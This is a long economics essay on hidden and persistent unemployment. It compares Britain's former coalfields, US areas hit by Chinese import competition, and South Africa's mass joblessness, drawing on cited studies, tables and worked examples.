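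The national total depends heavily on these choices. If illness justified 20% more claims than the benchmarks assume, the number of hidden unemployed could fall from 790,000 to about 430,000. The evidence of hidden unemployment is more secure in the worst-affected districts. In Blaenau Gwent, the benchmark would have to be about two and a half times as high to eliminate hidden unemployment there. The method could also underestimate the problem. If long periods without work damage people's health, they raise the local death rate and with it the benchmark, so the method would count some of the harm done by unemployment as unavoidable illness.

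Beatty and colleagues previously adjusted for health using the number of permanently sick people in the 1981 census, taken before most of the pits closed. For 2017, the old and new methods gave national totals that differed by only 35,000. The choice between these two health measures therefore seems to matter little, but this comparison does not test the choice of southern England as the standard.

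### Benefit rules and the meaning of full employment

Beatty and colleagues dispute another explanation, that the benefits themselves drew people out of work. They say that benefits did not rise in real terms while the number of claimants was surging, and that governments have tried to reduce the number since the 1990s. Beatty and Fothergill argued in *The diversion from 'unemployment' to 'sickness' across British regions and districts* (2005) that differences between places also count against a purely financial explanation. The main benefit rules were the same everywhere, but claim rates ranged from 2% or 3% in much of southern England to more than 13% in Blaenau Gwent.

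The benefits are still relevant, because the same payment is worth more relative to wages where jobs pay badly. As with disability insurance in the United States, the lack of good jobs and the availability of a benefit probably reinforced each other.

Southern England may also be an unrealistic standard for the rest of the country. In the South East, 46% of working-age people have a degree-level qualification, compared with 34% in the former coalfields, and a bad back matters less in an office than on a building site. Part of what the method counts as a shortage of jobs could therefore be a shortage of jobs that people with health problems and few qualifications can do. Beatty and colleagues largely agree, writing that the difficulty for many people is now finding a job that has acceptable pay and conditions, suits their abilities and can be reached without a car, rather than finding any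 job at all.

Beatty and colleagues argue that the record 1.2 million vacancies in Britain in autumn 2021 are a better measure of turnover than of a shortage of workers, because most vacancies arise when somebody moves to another job. A vacancy in Surrey is also of little use to someone in the Welsh Valleys who cannot afford to live there.

The figure of 790,000 is an estimate of how many more people would be working if the weaker parts of Britain had had labour markets like those of the southern counties. It could be wrong by several hundred thousand. Most of these people have given up looking for work, so the figure doesn't mean that 790,000 people would accept a job tomorrow.

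### The coalfields today

Fothergill and colleagues made the most recent comparison of the former coalfields with the rest of Britain. The figures below are for 2022 or 2023. The employment rates exclude students who are not working, because these students lower the rate in university towns and few of them live in the coalfields.

| | Former coalfields | Great Britain | South East England |
|---|---|---|---|
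| Unemployment rate | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Employment rate, ages 16–64 | 77.4% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| Incapacity benefit claimants, ages 16–64 | 11.3% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Disability benefit claimants, all ages | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| Employee jobs per 100 working-age residents | 57 | 75 | 74 |
| Men's median hourly pay (Britain = 100) | 94 | 100 | 109 |
| Women's median hourly pay (Britain = 100) | 93 | 100 | 103 |

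The coalfields would need another 90,000 residents in work to match the national employment rate, although unemployment alone would suggest a full recovery. That shortfall is 10,000 larger than in 2018. A larger share of people are outside the labour force in the coalfields than in the country as a whole, and long-term sickness accounts for almost all of the difference. Old mining injuries can't be the main cause, since nearly all former miners have reached pension age.

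The Coalfields Regeneration Trust reported that about one in twelve residents were on disability benefits in the 2019 edition of the study. The share has since risen to more than one in ten. People can claim these benefits whether or not they work. In December 2025 the government's Social Mobility Commission still found "entrenched disadvantage" in former mining and industrial areas, according to Nation.Cymru's *Former industrial areas of the UK remain in decline* (2025).

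An area can have high employment even when it is short of local jobs. South East England has slightly fewer jobs per resident than the national average, but its employment rate is the highest in the table, partly because many people commute to London. Commuting helps the coalfields too. About 2.59 million of their residents work, but the area has only 2.24 million jobs, including self-employment, so 350,000 more people commute out than in. Commuting works well in Lothian, which is next to Edinburgh, but less well in the Welsh Valleys, where the distances are greater and the population is too large for Cardiff and the other coastal cities to employ everyone who needs work.

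A larger share of working-age people receive out-of-work benefits in Britain's main regional cities (17.2%) than in the coalfields (16.6%), although those cities have 88 jobs for every 100 working-age residents. Having many jobs nearby is not enough to help people who are out of work if others get those jobs.

### Who works in the warehouses

The coalfields gained 220,000 employee jobs between 2012 and 2022, more than the coal industry had lost since the strike. Perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 of these were existing jobs that had counted as self-employment until the tax rules changed. Warehousing and wholesale firms, many of them on former colliery sites, added 62,000 jobs and now employ 176,000 people, almost as many as coal did just before the strike.

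Most of these jobs came too late for the miners. A man who was 30 when the strike ended in 1985 was 57 in 2012 and 67 in 2022. Many younger residents did not benefit either. The work is often badly paid and physically demanding, with irregular shifts. Fothergill and colleagues write that many local people, especially older and less fit ones, appear to avoid it. Employers turned to young migrants. In the Yorkshire, Nottinghamshire and Lancashire coalfields, the number of jobs in all industries grew by 119,000 between 2012 and 2022, while the number of working-age residents born abroad grew by 70,000 between 2011 and 2021. These figures do not show who took which job, but they make it unlikely that most of the new jobs went to local people who had been out of work.

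Call centres could have suited people no longer fit for manual work, but the figures have no separate category for call centre jobs. Finance and business services, which include many office jobs of this kind, account for only 8% of jobs in the coalfields, compared with 14% nationally. Many young people who might want such work leave for university and do not return.

### Why low wages and cheap sites did not attract enough employers

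The coalfields still have only about two thirds as many businesses per resident as the country as a whole, even though they had spare workers and empty land, which should give firms a reason to move there. Public agencies cleared most of the old colliery sites for new buildings.

A firm that pays £15 an hour elsewhere would save only about £1 an hour by paying 6% or 7% less. If a remote site adds more than that to the cost of transport, or makes it harder to find managers and skilled staff, the firm is better off staying where it is. Warehousing shows how much location matters. The Yorkshire coalfield, which is central and close to motorways, gained 26,000 warehouse jobs between 2012 and 2022. The South Wales coalfield lost about 500, although it had only 46 jobs for every 100 working-age residents and so presumably plenty of people who needed work.

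Wages might have had to fall much further to attract more firms. Britain had no national minimum wage until 1999, so the law did not stop most employers from paying less while the pits were closing. Miners who found new jobs accepted much lower pay than before, but many others found no work. The evidence shows that a moderate discount on wages was not enough, but not what a very large one would have done. If wages had fallen far enough, people would have been better off on benefits.

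Aylesham, a village in Kent whose colliery closed in 1987, did much better than most former pit villages. In the 2021 census, 76% of its working-age residents had a job, compared with 71% across England and Wales, 68% in Easington, 65% in Grimethorpe and 53% in Maerdy. Fothergill and colleagues think the main reason is that the Kent coalfield was small, so there were still jobs in neighbouring towns. In Yorkshire, Durham and South Wales, the neighbouring towns were losing their pits too. Aylesham recovered even though its colliery site is one of the few in the country that nobody has restored.

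## American areas hit by Chinese imports

The figures for Britain's coalfields do not show who took the new warehouse jobs, but economists have used payroll records to find out who took the new jobs in American areas whose factories lost business to Chinese imports. Compared with other areas, these areas had by 2019 gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in it, but former factory workers filled few of the new jobs.

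Between 1991 and 2007, annual US imports from China rose from $26 billion to $330 billion (in 2007 dollars), while exports to China reached only $57 billion. Most economists expected the effect on American workers to be mild. They thought someone who lost a job making furniture could move to another industry or town, and the losses would be spread thinly across everyone with similar skills.

### Isolating the effect of imports

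Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, tested this by comparing 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. They measured how much Chinese competition each zone faced between 1990 and 2007:

**exposure = sum over all industries of (zone's share of US jobs in the industry × growth in US imports from China in that industry) ÷ total jobs in the zone.**

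Suppose imports of Chinese furniture grow by $2 billion and a zone has 5% of the country's furniture workers. The formula assigns $100 million of the imports to that zone. If 100,000 people work there, its exposure from furniture is $1,000 per worker. The researchers also adjusted for the size of each zone's manufacturing sector, so they were mainly comparing areas that made things like toys, shoes and furniture with areas whose factories made goods that China exported less.

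Imports can also grow because Americans are buying more. In a housing boom, for example, furniture imports and American furniture jobs may rise together, hiding any harm from the imports. The researchers therefore predicted US import growth from the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture sales surge in all these countries at once, the cause is probably in China, where factories were becoming more productive and trade barriers were falling. This correction, which also reduces measurement error, raised the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs from 0.17 to 0.60 percentage points for every $1,000 of exposure.

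The method would still give a misleading estimate if demand rose in all the rich countries together, or if something else, such as automation, was destroying the same jobs everywhere. Leaving out computers, where shared demand was most likely, made the estimated loss slightly larger. Adjusting for how many people did routine work, which is easier to automate, changed it little. The researchers also checked whether the areas later hit hardest by Chinese imports were already losing factory jobs faster than others. Factory employment in these areas did somewhat better than elsewhere in the 1970s, and there was no clear difference in the 1980s.

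### Jobs, pay and benefits

The table shows the estimated effect of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker over ten years. Zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure differed by roughly that amount between 2000 and 2007.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs | −0.60 points |
| Share in other jobs | −0.18 points (could be zero) |
| Share unemployed | +0.22 points |
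| Share outside the labour force | +0.55 points |
| Average weekly pay | −0.8% |
| Household wage income per working-age adult | −$549 a year |
| Government benefits per resident, including medical care | +$58 a year |

Other local employers did not take on the people who lost factory jobs. Nearly three quarters of the fall in employment was matched by a rise in the number of people outside the labour force, much as in the coalfields, so the unemployment rate again did not reflect most of the fall. Among people with no education beyond high school, the employment rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for everyone else.

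Pay fell outside manufacturing but not measurably within it. The lowest-paid factory workers may have lost their jobs first, which would raise average pay among those who remained. In shops, restaurants and building firms, more people were competing for jobs while customers had less to spend. Among people with no college education, employment outside manufacturing fell by half a percentage point, about as much as their factory employment did.

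The rise in the number of people on federal disability insurance equalled about a tenth of the fall in employment. Spending on this insurance rose by $8.40 per resident, while spending on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lose their jobs to imports, rose by 23 cents. All benefits together replaced only a small part of the lost wages.

### After the imports levelled off

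*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that areas exposed to Chinese imports still had lower employment rates and lower incomes in 2019. Chinese manufacturing exports had stopped outpacing the rest of the world's in about 2010, so the damage should have faded by then if local economies adjust within a few years. Over the whole period, the imports reduced the share of working-age people working in manufacturing by an estimated 1.54 percentage points, and 86% of that loss appeared as a lower overall employment rate.

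The effects were worse where few residents had been to college and where local industry was highly specialised. Growing industries tend to look for graduates, so they had less reason to move to areas with few of them. In specialised areas, each closure may also lead to others by leaving the remaining firms with fewer suppliers and skilled workers nearby. Other shocks have had similarly long effects. Employment was still depressed in American coal-mining areas more than 25 years after the industry began to shrink in 1980, and in the areas hit hardest by the 2008 recession ten years after it ended.

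### How jobs can recover when employment rates do not

The people working in an area change as some leave or retire and others move in or reach working age, so the area's employment rate does not show what happened to its original workers. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used payroll records from 43 states, linked to census data, to follow individuals from 2000 to 2019. The records cover people aged 18 to 64 and show where each person worked, in which industry and how much they earned.

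These estimates compare a commuting zone with average exposure to Chinese imports to one that is a standard deviation more exposed, a typical difference from the average. Job gains and losses are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000. By 2010, the more exposed area had lost 0.8% in manufacturing and gained 0.5% outside it. By 2019, the manufacturing loss had grown to 1.4%, about one factory job in seven, but the gain outside manufacturing had reached 3.5%. The area therefore had more jobs than it would have had with average exposure, by 2.1% of its 2000 working-age population.

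But its employment rate was still about 1 percentage point lower, because its population had grown faster than its jobs. (The 2019 estimate was too imprecise to rule out a full recovery, but the 1.4-point gap estimated for 2010 was precise enough to do so.) A simplified example shows how a town can gain jobs while its employment rate falls. Suppose 700 of a town's 1,000 working-age adults have jobs, and a factory lays off 100 of them. Ten years later, clinics, schools and shops have added 130 jobs. Former factory workers take 30 of these, and school leavers and newcomers take the other 100. The town now has 730 people in work, more than before, but 70 of the laid-off factory workers still have no job. If the town now has 1,080 working-age adults, its employment rate has fallen from 70% to 67.6%.

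The payroll records make it possible to divide the real gain of 2.1% in the same way.

| Source of the change in jobs, 2000–2019 | Percentage of 2000 working-age population |
|---|---|
| More workers who were under 18 in 2000 | +1.68 |
| More adults who had no recorded job in 2000 | +1.04 |
| More existing workers who left employment | −0.42 |
| Fewer workers who left for jobs in other areas | +0.29 |
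| Fewer workers who came from jobs in other areas | −0.58 |
| Change in how many workers passed the age of 64 | about +0.10 |
| Total | +2.11 |

The table omits moves from manufacturing into other local work because they do not change the total. These moves came to only 0.2%, which is 14% of the fall in manufacturing jobs and 6% of the growth in other jobs.

### Who took the new jobs

More than half of the new jobs were in health and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. Women accounted for almost three quarters of the net increase in jobs. Essentially all of the increase went to US-born Hispanic people, with and without degrees, and to foreign-born graduates, most of them Asian. Employment fell among US-born white and Black people without degrees. Black workers without degrees accounted for nearly as much of the net job loss as white workers without degrees,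 although Black workers held only 9% of manufacturing jobs in 2000.

The new jobs also paid less. Autor and colleagues divided jobs into three equal groups by their pay in 2000. More than 80% of the manufacturing jobs that exposed areas lost were in the middle or top group. The bottom group accounted for 62% of the net job gain across all industries, and the top group for only 6%. The growing industries pay less than manufacturing does for similar workers. A lack of schooling can't explain the lower pay, because the newcomers were at least as educated as the people they replaced.

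The large role of newcomers depends partly on uncertain estimates of population growth. In their 2021 study, Autor and colleagues found that exposure reduced the number of foreign-born residents, while the payroll records show more foreign-born workers after 2010. By 2019, the working-age population of exposed areas had grown by an estimated 5% more than elsewhere, but the figure drops to 3% after adjusting for either population trends before 1990 or age structure. Some of the newcomers might therefore have come even without the imports.

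### What happened to the factory workers

People who worked in manufacturing in 2000 fared better in employment than in pay. By 2010, those from the more exposed area were almost 1 percentage point less likely to have a job than those from the average area, but most of that gap had closed by 2019. By then, for every 100 of them still under 65, about 2.5 more were working outside manufacturing in the same area, 1.2 fewer were in local manufacturing, and 1.6 fewer had jobs in another area, leaving about 0.3 fewer in work overall.

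The gap could have closed partly because older workers aged out of the comparison. Anyone who was 46 or older in 2000 had turned 65 by 2019 and was no longer counted, and about half of manufacturing workers in 2000 were at least 40. Older workers, who usually find it hardest to get another job, therefore had less and less influence on the result.

Workers who started in the middle third of earners became much less likely to reach the top third and more likely to fall to the bottom third. Many of them stayed in local manufacturing but missed the higher pay they would otherwise have reached. Workers who started in the bottom third had a sharper fall in employment. Those who started in the top third had almost caught up by 2019, mostly in well-paid jobs.

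The incumbents did not fully recover their lost earnings, but most stayed in the labour market. The average effects are small because many factory workers kept their jobs, even in exposed areas. The studies of displaced workers show much larger losses for the minority who lost their jobs.

### Why so few people moved away

Workers in the exposed areas became less likely to leave, whereas in standard models people leave an area that loses jobs until wages and employment there are back in line with the rest of the country. Within two years, the number who had taken jobs in other areas was lower by about half a percent of the working-age population. Migration did reduce the local workforce, but only because arrivals from jobs elsewhere fell by more than departures. Moves in and out declined mainly among US-born white and Black workers and people without degrees. Graduates became more likely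 to move in both directions.

Autor and colleagues offer three possible reasons why people stay but cannot determine which matters most. People may lack the money to move or depend on family nearby. The places they would normally move to may have lost factories too. When an area declines, its housing also becomes cheaper, which makes staying more attractive, especially for people who would receive the same benefits wherever they lived.

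Suppose a laid-off worker could earn $10,000 a year more in a growing city, but a similar home there costs $12,000 a year more. Moving would leave the worker $2,000 a year worse off, before moving costs. A homeowner would also get less for the old house. Cheap housing offsets some of people's lost income, but it also discourages them from leaving areas with few jobs.

Falling house prices and incomes also reduce local tax revenue and spending. Schools then have less money and restaurants have fewer customers, so a factory closure also eliminates jobs outside the factory. Pensions and public health insurance for the elderly may later have added jobs. As former factory workers grow older, federal money pays for their care and supports jobs in clinics and nursing homes. Autor and colleagues suggest that this may explain the growth in health jobs, but they have not tested it.

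*The Persistence of Local Joblessness* (Amior and Manning, 2018) gives a different account of why some American areas have had low employment for decades. It finds that people do move in large numbers, but jobs keep disappearing from the same places, so the population never falls fast enough to match. This is consistent with the continued decline of factory jobs in the exposed areas after 2010, but it does not explain why workers there became less likely to leave. The two studies also cover different periods and shocks, and migration may respond more to a slow decline that people can foresee than to a sudden one.

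### Do the studies overstate the damage?

The most important criticism is that comparing areas cannot show the effect on the whole country. Suppose an exposed area loses 100 jobs to imports, while a less exposed area gains 50 because its firms can buy cheaper Chinese parts. The difference between the areas is 150 jobs, but the country has lost only 50. The difference would be the same if the first area had lost 150 jobs and the second had gained none, and the country would then have lost 150.

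Robert Feenstra and co-authors concluded in 2019 that globalisation had, on balance, increased US manufacturing employment in the 2000s. Autor and colleagues reply that this is hard to reconcile with the large fall in manufacturing jobs at the time. But automation or weak demand could have destroyed more jobs than trade created. Even if trade created more jobs nationally than it destroyed, a new export job in Texas would not help a furniture worker who stayed in North Carolina.

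Nicholas Bloom and other economists found in 2024 that Chinese imports caused a shift from manufacturing to other jobs between 1997 and 2007, and that about 40% of this shift took place within the same firms. A company might close a factory in one area and expand its design or sales offices in another. Few of the factory workers seem to have moved to the new jobs, since payroll records show that workers exposed to import competition became less likely to take a job in a different area.

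Estimates of how much Chinese imports contributed to the national decline in manufacturing vary widely. In 2013, Autor and colleagues estimated 44% for 1990 to 2007 if all the growth in these imports had the same effect as the part caused by changes in China, and 21% if they counted only that part. In 2021, they estimated 55% for 2000 to 2019. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, which summarizes an earlier version of the 2021 study, gives 59.3%. In a published comment, Bertrand (2021) questioned how important China had been to the national decline, but accepted that extreme exposure may have badly hurt some communities for a long time.

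Cheaper goods also benefited consumers everywhere, including in the exposed areas. In the models that Autor and colleagues cite, the United States gained slightly overall. But real incomes fell in many areas, even with high estimates of what consumers saved. Stanford SCCEI estimates that 6.3% of the population had a net loss.

Statisticians have also questioned the precision of the original estimates. Areas with similar industries tend to have similar fortunes even when they are far apart, so the 722 zones provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. *Shift-Share Designs* (2018) corrected for this and found that the margin of error for manufacturing employment should be 26% to 65% wider. Centring the wider margin on the original estimate of 0.60 points gives a possible loss of about 0.3 to 0.9 points, a range that still excludes zero.

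Many studies adjust for how much manufacturing each area had in 1990. *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (2026) points out that this number already reflects factory closures in the 1980s, so adjusting for it can distort a test of whether exposed areas were declining before the imports arrived. The distortion almost disappears when the 1980 figure is used instead. This objection weakens one piece of supporting evidence, but does not by itself show that the estimated losses after 1990 are wrong.

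The usual method also assumes that imports affect only the zone where the competing factories are. According to *Heterogeneous Effects of Endogenous Treatments with Interference and Spillovers* (2025), they are likely to affect neighbouring zones too. If a factory's closure also hurts suppliers in the next zone, comparing the two zones understates the damage, because the second zone no longer shows what would have happened without the imports. The comparison overstates the damage if the next zone gains the factory's customers.

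None of these objections gives much reason to doubt that the exposed areas lost factory jobs and had lower employment for at least a decade. The national total of jobs lost and the size of the later recovery are far less certain.

### Helping places or helping workers

American economists have traditionally preferred helping people wherever they live to helping particular areas, because aid to a declining area may encourage people to stay there. Austin, Glaeser and Summers, in *Jobs for the Heartland* (2018), argue for an exception. They find that when employers' demand for workers rises, employment grows more in areas where many people are out of work. A wage subsidy should therefore bring more people into work per dollar there than in an area where nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

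Existing help has been too small or poorly targeted. Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021) reports that Trade Adjustment Assistance had a "vanishingly small" effect on incomes in exposed areas, and that the later tariffs on Chinese goods appear to have raised prices without creating jobs in the protected industries. Gordon Hanson, one of the researchers, suggested higher unemployment benefits or a larger tax credit for low-paid workers in affected areas, along with training designed for the region and advice for its remaining employers. There is little evidence yet on whether such policies repair the damage from imports.

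The payroll records show that young people, graduates and immigrants respond quickly when an area has vacancies, so they may take many of the jobs if a government subsidises employment there. Such subsidies can still be worthwhile, since local children need work when they grow up and new residents support local shops. But a 55-year-old former machinist might benefit more from a subsidy that employers receive only for hiring people who have been out of work for a long time.

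Most of the change in the exposed areas came from replacement, in which a new generation works in different industries, rather than reabsorption, in which the people who lost jobs return to work. Even within manufacturing, 56% of the jobs lost by 2019 were ones that people who were under 18 in 2000 would otherwise have taken.

An industry can shrink without laying anyone off, but only as fast as its workers leave. If their ages are spread evenly over a 40-year career, 2.5% retire each year. In the 43 states, manufacturing employment fell by 28% between 2000 and 2019, or about 1.8% a year, so on average retirement could have accounted for the whole decline. But factories often close all at once. When a plant with 400 workers shuts, about ten of them would have retired that year anyway. The other 390 need new jobs, and a rise in the area's total employment doesn't show whether they found them.

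## South Africa's mass unemployment

Most working-age adults in South Africa have no job, whereas in Britain and the United States the people shut out of work are a minority. South Africa's employment rate was 39.7% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Daily Trust's *Africa* (2026). It was 42.4% in the same quarter of 2019 and 40.7% in 2025, according to TIPS, a South African research organisation, which puts the international norm at about 60%. To reach 60%, South Africa would need to add about 8.6 million workers to the 16.8 million it has now, an increase of about half.

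South Africa's official unemployment rate was 33.7%, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026). This included 8.6 million people who were looking for work. Adding another 4.6 million people who were close to the labour market raised the rate to 44.0%. Of these, 3.7 million were discouraged job-seekers, who were available for work but had stopped looking. Among people aged 15 to 34, the official rate was 47.3%. Over the previous year, the number of people with jobs fell by 215,000 and the number of unemployed rose by 571,000.

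### A rise in unemployment without a collapse in employment

Nobody knows exactly how high unemployment was when apartheid, white minority rule and racial segregation, ended in 1994. A government review cited in BusinessTech's *South Africa unemployment* (2019) put it at 20%, but that figure left out the Bantustans, the territories the apartheid government had set aside for Black South Africans. *Why Has Unemployment Risen in the New South Africa?* (Banerjee, Galiani and colleagues, 2008) cites a national survey that gave 13%. The table combines that paper's later figures, for people aged 16 to 64, with the newest official ones.

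| Year | Employment rate | Unemployment rate | Including people not searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43.3% | 15.6% | 28.2% |
| 1997 | 37.5% | 22.1% | 38.0% |
| 2001 | 41.4% | 30.3% | 42.5% |
| 2005 | 41.9% | 26.7% | 41.1% |
| 2026 (third quarter) | 39.7% | 33.7% | 44.0% |

Between 1995 and 2001 the unemployment rate almost doubled, mainly because more people were looking for work. The employment rate fell by only 2 percentage points. Women's participation in the labour force rose from 41% to 53%, and most of the newcomers found no job. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that unemployment would have been about the same in 2005 as in 1995 if participation had not changed. A change in the surveys in 2000 may exaggerate the increase, but low employment clearly predates democracy.

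Since then, the number of jobs has grown more slowly than the working-age population. Figures in the *30-Year Macroeconomic Overview of South Africa*, from Stellenbosch University's Bureau for Economic Research, imply that the working-age population grew by about 71% between 1994 and 2023 and the number of jobs by about 50%. The number of unemployed people rose from 1.7 million to 7.9 million.

Unlike displaced miners or factory workers, many unemployed South Africans have never had a job. In 2005, 59% of the unemployed had never worked, and about two thirds of those had been looking for at least a year. But Banerjee and colleagues followed individuals over time and found that many moved in and out of work even when the overall unemployment rate was stable.

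### Poorer countries with less unemployment

Low productivity cannot be the whole explanation, because workers in many poorer countries produce less than South Africans do but are much less likely to be unemployed. The figures below are from the 1990s. South Africa's unemployment rate and the figures for other countries come from GPRG, a British research group on global poverty. South Africa's informal share comes from *Unemployment in South Africa* (Kingdon and Knight, 2000). Informal work includes street trading, casual labour and other work outside regular employment, though definitions vary between countries.

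| Country | Urban unemployment rate | Informal share of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 29.3% | about 30% |
| Kenya | 16.2% | 71.6% |
| Benin | 10.1% | 92.8% |
| Indonesia | 7.2% | 77.9% |
| Pakistan | 6.1% | 64.6% |

The contrast persisted in 2021, when unemployment was 35% in South Africa and 8% in India, according to GroundUp's *How unemployment has changed since 2000*. Unemployment rates can make a country's job market look better than it is when many women are outside the labour force, as in India. But Banerjee and colleagues also found that South Africa did badly compared with other African countries, where employment rates tend to be low. Informal work accounts for about a third of South African jobs, compared with just over half in other countries at a similar level of income.

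A street seller in Benin who earns a dollar or two a day produces very little, but she doesn't need an employer to hire her, and no wage floor applies to her. If she has no savings and nobody to support her, she will work for almost any income. Benin can therefore have low unemployment and severe poverty at the same time. A large informal sector doesn't guarantee low unemployment, however. In Mauritania, three quarters of jobs were informal, yet urban unemployment was 32%.

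### Whether the unemployed choose not to work

Using household surveys from the 1990s, Kingdon and Knight found that unemployed South Africans lived in poorer households than informal workers did. Their households' income per person was 31% of that in informal workers' households, and spending per person was 48%. This is evidence against the explanation that jobless people don't sell things on the street because their families can afford to support them. Households with more unemployed members were also less satisfied with their lives, even after adjusting for income, while informal work had no such effect.

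Among the unemployed, 37% had been unemployed for more than three years. They are unlikely to have been accepting poverty for a while so that they could search full-time for a better job, though the rest might have been.

These comparisons do not prove that an unemployed person could earn what existing informal workers earn. An informal hairdresser may have a chair, a good location and regular customers, and someone without any of these can't start out earning the same. Kingdon and Knight conclude that barriers keep people out of the better informal work, and that the work anyone can enter pays almost nothing.

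This makes it difficult to call unemployment either voluntary or involuntary. Suppose a town has 100 workers. Formal firms hire 60 of them at 50 rand an hour, and another 15 earn 10 rand an hour doing informal work. The other 25 would take a formal job at 50 rand, and perhaps at 30, but won't work for 10. Their unemployment is voluntary in the sense that they turn down informal work, but involuntary in the sense that they want formal jobs and can't get them.

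When a 1994 survey asked unemployed people for the lowest wage they would accept, about half gave a figure above what similar people with regular jobs earned. Some may expect too much from a formal job, but many seem to have answered with the wage they hoped for, or an opening bid. Kingdon and Knight describe women trained as machinists who first said they would need about 120 rand a week. When the interviewer asked whether they would take a job at a nearby factory for 64 rand, all said yes.

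Banerjee and colleagues are less certain that reservation wages are unimportant. They find that the state pension, which can support a whole household, may add to youth unemployment, though they don't consider it the main cause.

### Growth that bypassed unskilled workers

Demand for unskilled workers in South Africa was already weakening before apartheid ended. Between 1970 and 2005, employment grew by 1.3% a year and the working-age population by 2.7%, according to Banerjee and colleagues. At those rates, the number of jobs per working-age person would have fallen by more than a third.

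The kind of work changed too. Excluding domestic workers, agriculture's share of employment fell from 33% to 11% and mining's from 9% to 4%, while finance's rose from 3% to 11%. The share of workers who had finished secondary school rose from 7% to 47%. Part of that increase reflects better schooling in the whole population, but firms were also replacing unskilled workers with skilled ones.

Chances of having a job now vary widely with schooling. In 2005, 3% of university graduates in the labour force were unemployed, compared with 30% of people who had not passed the matric, the final school exam. The rate was only slightly lower, at 28%, for people whose highest qualification was the matric. The apartheid government had deliberately given Black children a worse education, so many adults entered the new labour market with few of the skills that growing industries needed.

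Faster growth creates jobs. According to BER, employment grew by more than 3% a year in the six years before the 2008 financial crisis, and that growth then slowed along with the economy. But the jobs that followed did little for people without qualifications. Manufacturing lost a quarter of its jobs between 2008 and 2023, and BER argues that the growing service industries cannot absorb the unskilled and semi-skilled workers whom factories and building firms no longer need.

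Wages did not fall far enough for employers to want all these workers again. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that average real wages fell by about 10% between 1995 and 2005, although they cite another estimate of a 4% rise. They argue that the fall needed to give everyone a job would have been too large for society to accept. Wages also seem to stop responding to unemployment once it is high enough. Kingdon and Knight, whom they cite, found that pay was lower in areas with more unemployment, but only up to an unemployment rate of about 30%.

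### Wage floors agreed by large firms and unions

In many South African industries, employers and unions negotiate minimum wages through bargaining councils. The agreement can be extended to every firm in the industry and region, including small firms that took no part in the talks. Suppose a large, unionised furniture maker already pays 22 rand an hour and the council sets a minimum of 20. A small workshop nearby pays 14 rand, and each worker brings in 17 rand an hour after other costs. The agreement costs the large firm nothing, but the workshop would lose 3 rand on every hour of work. It would have to become more productive, evade the rule or close.

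*High Unemployment Yet Few Small Firms* (Magruder, 2012) tested whether this happens by comparing neighbouring districts where an agreement covered one but not the other. Neighbouring districts tend to have similar economies, so a difference in employment at the boundary may be due to the agreement. The study looked at furniture making, construction, retail, and hotels and restaurants across 329 districts from 2000 to 2003. The agreements' coverage also changed during those years. In retail, for example, it went from 15 districts to 61 in a single year.

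Agreements reduced employment in an industry by 8% to 13%, and small firms accounted for most of the loss. Wages in covered districts were roughly 8% to 16% higher, after adjusting for workers' sex, schooling, race and experience. As in the furniture example, wages rose mostly in small firms and hardly at all in large ones.

The method could mislead if councils formed in places where an industry was already different, so Magruder repeated the analysis with many definitions of a neighbouring area. The estimated losses stayed similar, although the effect on total employment was no longer statistically significant when he compared each district with all others within 50 miles, weighted equally. Comparisons based only on differences between places gave larger losses, of 10% to 23%, but were less stable.

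Bassier (2022), in *Collective bargaining and spillovers in local labor markets*, found by contrast that employment changed little when councils' agreements raised minimum wages sharply, and his estimates rule out large job losses. He linked more than 11 years of agreements by 34 councils to records of individual workers and their employers. After a sharp increase in the minimum, pay rose by about 4% in covered firms and by about 3.5% in firms that competed with them for workers. He argues that many employers can hold wages below the value of what workers produce, so they can afford to pay more without cutting jobs.

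Both findings can be right, because Bassier's records cover only formal firms and many of the smallest businesses are unregistered. A study of existing firms also can't count the workshops that never opened because the minimum wage was too high. An essay published by the Helen Suzman Foundation, a South African think tank, describes similar losses in the clothing industry, where fast-rising minimum wages outside the big cities put many labour-intensive producers out of business, while government subsidies helped makers of more expensive clothes buy better machines. But Chinese competition was also hurting the industry at the time.

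Even if Magruder's estimates are right, bargaining councils explain only a small part of South African unemployment. They covered 30% of formal workers in 2005, up from 15% in 1995, according to Bhorat, van der Westhuizen and Goga (2009) in *Analysing Wage Formation in the South African Labour Market*. The country had about 9.4 million employees in 2005, so the councils covered at most 2.8 million. If agreements had reduced employment among these workers by 8% to 13%, there would have been roughly 240,000 to 420,000 more jobs without them, equal to 6% to 10% of the 4.3 million people then unemployed. The share could be higher if agreements also raise wages in firms they do not cover, as Bassier found.

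### Distance and contacts

Under apartheid, the Group Areas Act and similar laws forced Black South Africans to live in townships on the edges of cities or in distant rural areas. These laws have been repealed, but most of the housing is still where the government put it. Banerjee and colleagues find that searching for work is less effective for Black South Africans than for white ones. They think distance from business centres and the lack of affordable public transport are likely reasons.

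Travel costs make it harder to find a job and to keep it. If a job pays 200 rand a day and the return fare is 60 rand, the worker keeps 140 rand. Someone who needs at least 150 rand to make the day worthwhile will turn the job down, although they would take it if they lived next door. Each trip to look for work costs the same fare. If one trip in 40 leads to a job, finding one costs 2,400 rand on average, or 12 days' pay, which a person without an income may not be able to raise.

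Discrimination can do more damage when job search is this expensive. If employers' prejudice reduces the chance of success from one trip in 40 to one in 50, the expected cost of finding a job rises to 3,000 rand, and some people will give up. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of discrimination, combined with high search costs, could produce unemployment as high as South Africa's.

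Distance from cities explains only part of South Africa's unemployment. The unemployment rate in 2023 was 40% in the largely rural Eastern Cape and 21% in the Western Cape, which includes Cape Town. But it was 34% in Gauteng, the province of Johannesburg and Pretoria, where many people move to find work.

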